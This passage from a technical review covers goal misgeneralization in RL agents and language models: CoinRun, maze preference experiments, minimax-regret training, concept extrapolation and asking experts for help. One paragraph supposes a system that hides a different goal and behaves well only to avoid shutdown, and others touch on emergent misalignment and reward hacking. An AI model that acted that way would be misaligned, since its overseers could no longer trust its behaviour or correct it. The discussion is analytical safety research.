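The ambiguity explains the failure in CoinRun but does not make the agent's behavior correct. The reward function gives 10 for the coin wherever it is and nothing for reaching the end without it. The agent therefore does badly on the same reward it was trained on, and we can judge it without guessing what its designers intended. In Maze II, the training reward does not cover yellow gems or red lines, so the agent's choice between them cannot be called wrong unless the designers say which one they want.

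It is weaker for some of the other examples, because training contained evidence against the proxy. The Monster Gridworld agent got rewards for apples and never for shields. The Keys and Chests agent got rewards only for chests. In Maze I, the corner and the cheese were often in different places once the researchers enlarged the region. A proxy can persist despite such evidence because it already earns so much reward in training that correcting it adds little.

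One commenter on *More examples of goal misgeneralization* objected that an agent that cannot learn during testing cannot adapt when its environment changes. This is true of the CoinRun agent. But Tree Gridworld allowed learning throughout, and its agent learned not to cut down too many trees only after they were gone. The agent that followed the misleading bot could see its rewards fall but kept following it. Its policy could have used that information, but training had not taught it to.

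In a more worrying version of the ambiguity, an AI system knows that its designers will shut it down if it behaves badly. Shah and colleagues compare a system that has the intended goal with one that has another goal but behaves well to avoid being shut down. Both would act the same way in training, so rewards based only on behavior could not distinguish them. The argument is hypothetical, and none of their experiments showed such a system.

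### Goals and shortcuts

A classifier that labels animals as wolves when the image contains snow has learned a shortcut. Shah and colleagues say one can also describe this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. They say the same of classifiers that recognize rulers instead of skin tumors, or hospitals instead of pneumonia. But if every shortcut is a goal, the word "goal" adds nothing to the explanation. Their definition does not require a model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

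Langosco and colleagues have a better case for using the word "goal" in reinforcement learning. An agent's skills concern how the environment works, and its goal concerns which outcomes it brings about. These are hard to tell apart in a classifier, which gives one answer at a time. The Maze I agent can navigate many different mazes to the same corner. Saying that its goal is the corner predicts hundreds of routes much more simply than a list of visual cues would.

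The CoinRun agent is closer to the borderline. It has to time its jumps and avoid enemies, but almost everything it does also fits a general tendency to move right. Shimi similarly noted that going to the corner of a maze is much more complicated than moving right. The permeable wall showed that the actor and critic had learned different things, which makes it even harder to say that the agent has a single true goal.

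The distinction also matters because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down. When the bot visited locations in the wrong order, an agent that followed it received large negative rewards, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have given a reward of 0 or 1. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can also cause harm, but it does not take a series of actions that make the harm worse.

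Researchers do not always distinguish the two kinds of failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralization in which an agent trained with a goal and lava in fixed positions got stuck when either was moved. This looks more like a capability failure under both definitions, since the agent did not competently reach any other goal.

### Language models since 2025

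A recent experiment resembles Keys and Chests. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text descriptions of small grids and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always got the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs.

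Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games. If so, a goal-like habit from training interfered with the instructions in the prompt. However, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with a useless key, so it did not meet the requirement of low reward on the intended goal. In another test with two equally short routes, it took the one with a key about two-thirds of the time. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance in 100 pairs of runs. The key distracted the model, but there is little evidence that the model was pursuing it instead of the goal.

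The same study shows why goals are hard to infer from behavior. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so the model may have been heading for the correct goal with an inaccurate map. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid. Changing the model's internal activity affected its moves only when the researchers intervened in all layers at once, and they do not claim to have shown that the map causes the behavior.

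Emergent misalignment is a more serious failure, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this alongside goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization. In both cases, the training data fits more than one rule. Examples of bad financial advice fit both "give bad advice about money" and "give bad advice about everything", and the model may learn the broader rule.

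But the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from correct rewards, while the model in these experiments learned from examples of bad behavior. General misbehavior is also much less specific than running to the end of a level. To count it as goal misgeneralization, researchers would need to identify a particular goal that the model pursues competently in new situations.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for such a goal inside the model. Its method, GOALSCOPE, takes an internal signal from one run of a model and inserts it into another run to see what text results. The paper applies this to a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and examines the four prompts out of eight where this version's answer clearly differed from the original model's. The resulting text was sensible, even though the researchers had found the signal using programming tasks. This is a small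 test. Some of the text also reads like the beginning of an answer, so the signal might represent what the model is about to write instead of a goal that persists across tasks.

Reward hacking is less similar to the CoinRun result. An agent that hacks its reward gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend, whereas the CoinRun agent gets a low score on a reward function that correctly describes the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) places language models in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017.

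Of these cases, Gopher's unnecessary questions are still the closest match to CoinRun. The examples in the prompt were correct and always included asking a question, and the model kept asking even when there was nothing to find out. The harm was trivial, though, and it is debatable whether a habit copied from ten examples counts as a goal.

More consequential failures in deployed models will be harder to classify. The question about InstructGPT depended on how human raters had scored harmful answers, which even its developers could only guess. Shah and colleagues expect such questions to get harder as systems and their training grow more complex.

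## What decides which goal an agent learns

When the rewards in training fit more than one goal, something besides the rewards determines which one the agent learns. In experiments with small mazes, the learned goal depended on how strongly the network responded to each feature of the goal, what the agent had trained on earlier, and how often the training levels separated the intended goal from a proxy.

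### Measuring an agent's preferences

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find colored shapes in mazes of 8 × 8 cells. An agent got a reward of 1 for reaching its goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, so short routes earned the most reward. The goals combined three colors (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

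The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps of PPO. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

For the test, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either, over 100 episodes. They added a new color, green, and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. The 108 agents had only seen one object at a time, so their training did not determine how they would choose between two.

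To find out whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of score that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object with a 200-point lead over another should win about 76% of the time. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A should beat C about 91% of the time. Circular or erratic preferences would break this pattern. A score of zero corresponds to reaching neither object, and the average object scored below zero because agents did not pursue most objects.

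Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure leaves out near-ties and covers about 190 additional agents, many of which trained in mazes with a second, unrewarded object.

### Features that stand out

Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature, such as all red objects or all crosses. Among agents with one stage of training, shape usually affected the choice more than color did. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

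In Maze II, by contrast, agents trained on a yellow line usually followed color, going to a yellow gem instead of a red line. Langosco and colleagues used Procgen's graphics, a single training target and a deeper network based on IMPALA. Brown and Young used plain symbols on a grid, 12 targets and a network with only three convolutional layers. Any of these differences could have affected the result. Results for the agent trained on a red diamond show that the choice also depends on the particular color and shape. A diagonal line may be a weak cue and yellow a strong one, although neither experiment tested this.

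In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) directly changed how prominent a feature was. Their agent controlled a mouse in a maze that contained a piece of cheese and a dish. Only the cheese earned a reward, but the two were in the same place in most training levels. The agent's input was a stack of grids of zeros and ones, one of which marked the cheese's position.

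When a single grid marked the dish as well, agents went to the cheese fairly reliably in tests that separated the two, even if few training levels had separated them. When several identical grids marked the dish, agents with ordinary training became much more likely to go to the dish. The extra grids added no information and did not change the reward, so prominence alone can affect which goal an agent learns.

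### Goals that persist from earlier training

Brown and Young found that when an agent was trained on one goal and then another, the earlier goal continued to influence its choices. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. Afterwards it valued crosses, but it also valued blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

To test this across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed in one feature of the first goal. A feature that appeared only in the first stage scored much higher at the end of training than it did in agents trained with another feature in its place. Agents trained on more distinct features also pursued more kinds of objects.

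The results changed when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists have observed a similar effect, called blocking, in animals. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

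An agent that already goes to red objects will get the reward for reaching a red cross without learning anything about crosses, so training does little to change its behavior. The training curves fit this explanation. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but sometimes it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued.

Order matters when goals share a feature. Crosses often had a much lower value when they appeared in the second goal than in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the two goals had nothing in common.

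### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's choices from the list of goals it trained on. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colors and shapes in the test, and simulates how training would change them. The method has six steps:

1. Describe each object with a list φ of ten entries, which are 1 for the object's color and shape and 0 for everything else.
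2. Calculate the object's value, v = φ · Sw. Here w contains the ten latent numbers, and the saliency matrix S controls how strongly they affect each feature.
3. Convert the values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a is exp(v_a)/(exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate training on a goal g. If g is the only object, the probability of reaching it is p = exp(v_g)/(exp(v_g) + 1). Change w in 100 small steps that increase p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is highest when p is one half. The setting τ keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect.
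5. If there is a second stage, continue from the values of w at the end of the first.
6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to improve the fit.

The last step finds one set of 57 settings for all 298 agents. Predicting a new agent then requires only its list of goals and any unrewarded objects in its training mazes.

In step 4, the direction of each change is

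(1 − τ · v_g) · p · (1 − p) · Sᵀφ_g

The change becomes zero when v_g = 1/τ, so training raises the goal's value to that level and then stops. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a target value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. If training continues until it reaches the target, the new latent numbers are

w_new = w + [(1/τ − v_g)/‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] · Sᵀφ_g

Geometrically, this moves w by the shortest path to the set of points where the goal has its target value.

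A simplified example shows how this produces both persistence and blocking. In the fitted model, the strengths of red, cross and diamond are about 4.5, 8.9 and 3.5. Suppose every feature's value starts at zero and training on one feature does not directly affect the others. Each stage then adds enough value to bring the goal to 1.43, divided between the goal's color and shape in proportion to their strengths.

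| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.81 because it is red. Training on the red cross adds only another 0.63, of which 0.41 goes to the cross shape. The shape would have gained 0.95 without the earlier stage. The diamond shape keeps its value of 0.63 because training on a red cross doesn't change it. Reversing the order of training leaves the value of red the same but more than doubles the value of the cross shape.

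The full model drops both simplifications. Features start with slightly negative values, and training on one can raise or lower the value of another. Real agents also showed this kind of interaction.

### How well the predictions work

Brown and Young measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared the full method with a version that ignores the order of the stages and another that uses only the last stage.

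| Model | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model that adds up separate values for color and shape could get an error below 0.125 on all the agents. The full method therefore achieves about 89% of the possible improvement over predicting equal chances. It identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the "neither" outcome and rescaled the other two. It also predicted two-stage agents reasonably well when fitted only to one-stage agents, which is a harder test because the fitted settings had to work for a different kind of training.

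Earlier training clearly matters, because predictions based only on the last stage are much worse. The order of the stages matters much less on average. One reason may be that order had a strong effect only when goals shared a feature. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without a second object, 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature. Brown and Young also acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

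All the agents used the same network design and training algorithm, and each had a single training run. The preference for shape may be specific to convolutional networks. Brown and Young hope the work will eventually help explain language models, which also go through several stages of training. But the method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of a few visible features, and a language model's goals may not break down into separate parts like this.

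### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

Designers can also influence the learned goal by training on more distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has an expected return under the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible on that level.

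In the mouse's maze, a level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is on the dish and usually distinguishing if the cheese is elsewhere, because the shortest route to the dish may then miss the cheese. But if a wall cuts the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets zero reward, so the level provides no evidence against the proxy.

Ordinary training maximizes expected value, the average return over a fixed distribution of levels Λ:

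V(π; Λ) = E_{θ~Λ}[V(π; θ)]

Real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies

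V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V(·; Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max V(·; Λ_deploy) − βC

A policy can be good enough to pass training and still fall short by more than βC in deployment. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

For example, suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and an average loss of up to 0.02 is acceptable in training. A policy that ignores the intended goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so it passes. If 90% of the deployment levels are distinguishing and following the proxy loses more than 0.8 on each, the policy's average loss in deployment is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

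A larger share of distinguishing levels in training would rule this policy out. If pursuing the proxy incurred a loss of exactly 0.8 on each of these levels, the policy would exceed the permitted loss once they made up more than 2.5% of the training levels. The theorem shows only that a bad policy can stay within the permitted loss. Whether training finds that policy instead of a better one depends on factors such as how prominent the features are.

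### Training against the largest regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The regret on a distribution of levels, G(π; Λ), is the average over its levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any distribution is as small as possible:

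min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

A program called the adversary tries to find levels on which the agent has high regret, and the agent then trains on them. If the agent always goes to the dish, the adversary should choose levels with the cheese somewhere else. The lost reward is enough to identify these levels, so the adversary needs no information about which object is the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every policy within ε of the minimax optimum satisfies

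V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(·; Λ_deploy) − ε

This holds because, if the agent can observe everything relevant about a level, some policy is optimal on every level and so has no regret on any of them. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on any distribution, including the one in deployment. In the example above, with ε still at 0.02, the loss in deployment is at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.72.

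Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels must be within ε of the minimax optimum. A designer who wants protection against every shift within a set of levels therefore needs a policy that meets this standard, although other training methods might also find one.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The adversary must be able to find or create the distinguishing levels before deployment. If no simulator or generator can produce them, the agent may instead have to ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.
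- The reward must be correct on those levels. Designers may not have checked a reward function in rare cases, and an adversary that searches for such cases could train the agent on faulty rewards.
- The adversary must find levels with nearly the highest regret. If it misses the maximum by some amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount.
- The agent must be able to observe the level. If two levels look identical but require opposite actions, some regret is unavoidable. The agent may then have no incentive to reduce its regret on other levels below that amount.

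Searching for levels with low return instead of high regret does not work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze where a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner. For most training mixtures, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary chose, compared with 18% when the generator put the cheese in the corner at random. The return on an unsolvable level is always zero, so the agent learns nothing from it. The regret is also zero, so an adversary that searches for high regret does not favor such levels.

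### Gridworld experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games on 13 × 13 grids, based on the mazes of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Each trained agent played 256 levels from a generator that produces mostly distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

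| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels had prevented most failures, so no single percentage is safe in every game. Below these thresholds, agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they had low returns on the intended goal but high returns on the proxy, so loss of skill alone does not explain the failures.

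The researchers compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. ACCEL also makes new levels by editing existing ones, for example by moving walls or changing where the mouse starts. In the main experiments, these edits could copy and vary a distinguishing level but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into one.

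Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever had on that level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best possible return exactly. In Keys and Chests, this meant checking 21,600 possible sequences of keys and chests for each level, which would be impossible in most real tasks.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer, while ordinary training needed 10%. The adversary generally chose distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the original mixture. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

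Regret-based training takes more computation. Each run in the two cheese games took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training. But the extra time does not explain the whole advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, extending ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion helped when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but with smaller shares, ordinary training still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

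### Where regret-based training failed

The theorem guarantees protection no matter how rare distinguishing levels are in the original mixture, but the methods tested did not achieve this. Each did worse once distinguishing levels became too rare, except ACCEL with exact regret, which failed only when there were none. An adversary that can only select or vary existing levels cannot use a kind of level it never encounters.

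Giving the adversary more freedom solved this problem. When ACCEL's edits could also move the cheese, or change the number of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. But this works only if the edits someone has chosen to allow happen to separate the intended goal from the proxy. In CoinRun, an editor that could change walls and monsters but not the coin's position would never reveal that an agent had learned the wrong goal.

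The practical estimate of regret caused the clearest failure, in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in this game have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent that chases keys is unlikely to get a high return by chance. Its highest return so far is then well below the best possible return, so the estimated regret is small and the adversary avoids the levels that the agent most needs.

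Suppose the best possible return on such a level is 3, but the agent has never got more than 1 and now averages 0.9. Its true regret is 2.1, but the estimate is only 0.1. The adversary would instead choose a familiar level where the agent once got 2 and now averages 1.5, because the estimated regret there is 0.5.

The researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze and found that some agents that did well on average had low returns for particular positions. Better methods and more distinguishing levels generally reduced the number of these failures.

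### Learning from unrewarded test levels

Sometimes designers can observe the new situation but cannot provide rewards there. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested in *CoinRun* whether an agent could use such observations to correct its goal. They used the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, where Armstrong and one co-author worked. The paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it works in detail, so outside researchers could not repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

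The ACE agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels with rewards. It then explored 50 levels with coins in random places, without rewards, and saved images from the first 50 steps. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions. One gave high values to reaching the end of the level, and the other to reaching the coin.

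This approach relies on the new levels to separate goals that the training rewards could not. Both reward functions fit the original levels equally well, but they disagree on images where the coin is away from the end. Armstrong and colleagues tried two ways to resolve the disagreement. One agent, which they called "prudent", maximized the average of the two functions. For the other, a person could look at an example image for each function and choose the right function. This second agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

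The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with random coins and compared them with a simple program that always moves or jumps right:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The share of levels in which ACE got the coin was 12.57 percentage points higher than the standard agent's. Armstrong and colleagues call this more than a fourfold improvement because they compare each agent's lead over the simple program, which was 16.20 percentage points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. In one example, ACE turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall.

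The paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of the levels. Some of these failures may be deaths rather than mistakes about the goal. But the comparison doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, which would have shown how high a score was possible. The human choice, though only between two images, also provides information about the intended reward. The prudent agent's smaller gain is better evidence of what the method can do without that help.

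ACE also depends on seeing the right kind of new level before the final test. Like the unlabeled images in WILDS 2.0, these levels show how the new situation differs from training. If the coin had stayed at the end in all 50 exploration levels, the algorithm would have had no disagreement to show a person.

### Goals described in words

Designers could also state the goal in words. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" mean different things even when following either one earns the same reward. Giulio Starace investigated this idea in a 2023 master's thesis. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the thesis as using natural-language task descriptions to influence which goal an agent learns.

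A description of the goal helps only if the agent connects the words to the right things. An agent trained from scratch on ordinary CoinRun levels could learn that "get the coin" means "go right", because the two always occur together. Training on other tasks, or on text and images from other sources, could teach it the difference.

*STEVE-1* (2023) shows that broad training does not remove the problem. The agent follows instructions in the video game Minecraft, using a model that connects text with video of the game. When its developers showed it a video of someone punching a cow, it sometimes punched the nearest animal instead. They think this comes from the same ability to generalize that makes the agent useful when the exact object in an instruction isn't nearby. Substituting another animal is a mistake only when there is a cow to punch.

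The developers noticed fewer such mistakes with more training data. When they asked a version trained on less data to look up and punch a tree to get wood, it often looked up and punched the air. A version trained on more data first walked to a nearby tree. The developers observed this in a few behaviors, and they call for closer measurement of how the problem changes with scale. Punching the air could also mean that the agent had learned the movements in the instruction but not their purpose.

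## Whether an agent can notice that it should stop or ask for help

If designers have no training levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy, they may still be able to let the agent ask an expert for help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions this as an alternative to its own method. The agent would have to ask before it went wrong, so it would need some signal that a level was unfamiliar. The usual signals would arguably fail in CoinRun when the coin is in a new place, as in the levels Langosco and colleagues used.

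The character, coin, walls and monsters in those levels look the same as in training, and only their arrangement is new. An agent that has learned to run right will do so wherever the coin is, so its action probabilities should be as concentrated on one action as usual. Its internal features may not reveal the change either, because it could earn full reward in training without representing the coin. Li and colleagues similarly argue that image classifiers learn only the features they need to predict their training labels.

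The critic's value estimates are no more promising as a warning signal. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, they depended on the end wall rather than the coin, so a warning based on them would probably come only when the agent reached the wall and got no reward.

This argument isn't conclusive. A network can retain information that its task does not require, and a separate detector could examine the image directly.

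### An expert for the CoinRun agent

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested the idea with two PPO agents. One trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, and the other, the expert, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 random-coin levels. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that one step.

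They tried two kinds of signal:

- Five measures used the agent's action distribution: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability and the logit of the action it had sampled, and the entropy, or spread, of the distribution.
- Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, then scores new inputs by their distance from it. The researchers applied it to the game images and, separately, to the features in the policy's next-to-last layer.

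They did not test value estimates. They set the thresholds using ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest action probability was below the 20th percentile of the values recorded on those levels. With this threshold, the agent asked on very close to 20% of steps in the random-coin levels, and the match was similarly close for other percentiles. The agent was therefore about as confident overall as it had been in training, as expected from the argument.

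Every method got the coin more often than the agent did without help, even when requests were rare. But with the action-based signals, the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that the expected reward is not coming. A simpler explanation is that the agent had never learned what to do after reaching the wall.

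Deep SVDD clearly outperformed the action-based signals when it used the policy's features, but only slightly when it used raw images. The coin covers few pixels, so its position may have had little effect on the image score. With the policy's features, requests for help were spread throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between them and the appearance of the coin.

### Random requests did as well

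An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than the action-based methods and about as well as Deep SVDD. The improvement over no help therefore shows that the expert was useful, but it is not evidence that the agent could tell when it needed help. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because many came early, before the agent had made a mistake.

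Better timing was possible. Two controllers trained with PPO directly on the random-coin levels learned when to use the agent's action and when to use the expert's. Both did far better than all the other methods, and even better than the expert playing alone. They are not practical, because designers would seldom have access to both the expert and the test levels during training.

The controller that received the game image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other controller received only the agent's features and requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It tended to request help near ledges, where many of the coins were, so that the expert could choose how to jump.

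Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The features may contain information about the coin that the controller did not use because asking for help near ledges already worked well. Training a small classifier to find the coin's position from the features would test this more directly. The coin also seemed to slightly influence Langosco and colleagues' agents, which suggests that their networks retained some information about it.

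### Scoring return against requests

Asking for help more often usually raises an agent's return, so a fair test compares methods at the same request rate. Trinh and colleagues do not include a penalty for requests in the reward, and they plot return against the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

Suppose a level takes 20 steps and the agent runs past a coin worth 10. It gets the coin only if the expert acts on at least one of the three steps just before it. The agent spends the last six steps at the wall, where help comes too late. If it asks at random with probability p, its expected return is

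10 · (1 − (1 − p)³)

| Share of steps with a request | Asks only at the wall | Asks at random | Asks first near the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 30% | 0 | 6.6 | 10 |

Suppose one detector asks for help on 10% of steps and gets a return of 3, while another asks on 30% of steps and gets a return of 6. The second does worse than asking at random on 30% of steps, while the first does slightly better than asking at random on 10%. Comparing them with an agent that never asks would not show this.

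According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system making a single decision with a known penalty for asking for help should defer to an expert when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus that penalty. In a task with many steps, early requests are more valuable if a mistake cannot be undone.

The rule works only if the agent can estimate how much return it would lose by acting without the expert. Suppose the expert would get an average return of 9 on a level and asking for help reduces the return by 1. The agent should then ask if its own expected return is below 8. If its true expected return is 3 but its critic predicts 9.5 because the wall is near, it will not ask. The wrong goal that makes an agent need help may therefore also keep it from recognizing that need.

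### Choosing a threshold without the test levels

Trinh and colleagues could use ordinary levels to set how often an agent asked for help, but not to determine which rate would be best on the new levels. Even a strict threshold that flags only 5% of ordinary steps produces about five unnecessary requests in an ordinary 100-step episode.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, studied this problem with a benchmark called YRC-Bench. A novice agent trains on one set of tasks, then faces different ones with an expert available. At each step, a coordination policy decides which of them acts, so the novice can also take back control. The policy has to be ready before the novice has ever worked with the expert. The 19 environments include grid mazes, Procgen games and tasks for a robot arm. Danesh and colleagues subtract a cost for each step on which the expert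 acts:

α · (expert's average return / expert's average episode length)

At α = 1, an agent that always asks for help has a net return of about zero. The final score is the area under the curve of net return against α, so it covers a range of penalties for asking for help.

In the 20-step example, an expert that always gets the coin earns an average of 0.5 per step. At α = 0.4, each request for help subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. The agent's net reward is 6 if it always asks, about 7.0 if it asks at random on 63% of steps, and 9.8 if it asks only once, near the coin. The best rate for random requests depends on the penalty per request and on how many steps allow the expert to help, and designers may not know either in advance.

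Danesh and colleagues choose a threshold without the test tasks by simulating the need for help on the training tasks. They train a deliberately weakened novice, let the ordinary novice act as its expert, and choose the threshold with the highest net return for this pair. This still requires some knowledge of the shift, because the weakened novice should do about as badly in training as the ordinary novice will in the test. They use the ordinary novice's test return to check this and exclude environments where they cannot get a reasonable match.

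In 14 of the 19 environments, a method tuned in this way did best. In the other five, a fixed rule did best, such as always asking for help or asking at random on half the steps. None of the 23 methods came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability was among the strongest. Tuning on the real test conditions instead of the simulated ones usually made little difference, but it helped noticeably in CoinRun and Bossfight.

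Controllers trained with the expert on the test tasks did substantially better in ten environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule, and that choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem.

Scores based on the agent's action logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, but Deep SVDD did better in the moved-coin experiment. The kind of shift may explain the difference. In YRC-Bench, CoinRun changes from easy levels to hard ones, where an agent may be unsure how to act. When the coin is moved, the agent can remain confident about running right. One caveat to this comparison is that the paper's appendix describes Deep SVDD as handing over control when the anomaly score is low, which would be backwards if high scores indicate unfamiliar inputs. This may only be an error in the description.

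The simulation would probably not help when the coin has been moved. A weakened CoinRun novice might fall or hit a monster, but the coin would still be at the end of every training level, so no threshold would earn a higher return by asking for help when the coin is somewhere else.

### Detecting faults in sensors and physics

Other benchmarks test whether a detector can identify a change in an agent's environment, without involving an expert. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changes the physics of simple environments or corrupts the observations in visual ones. Of the three uncertainty methods tested, ensembles detected the changes best.

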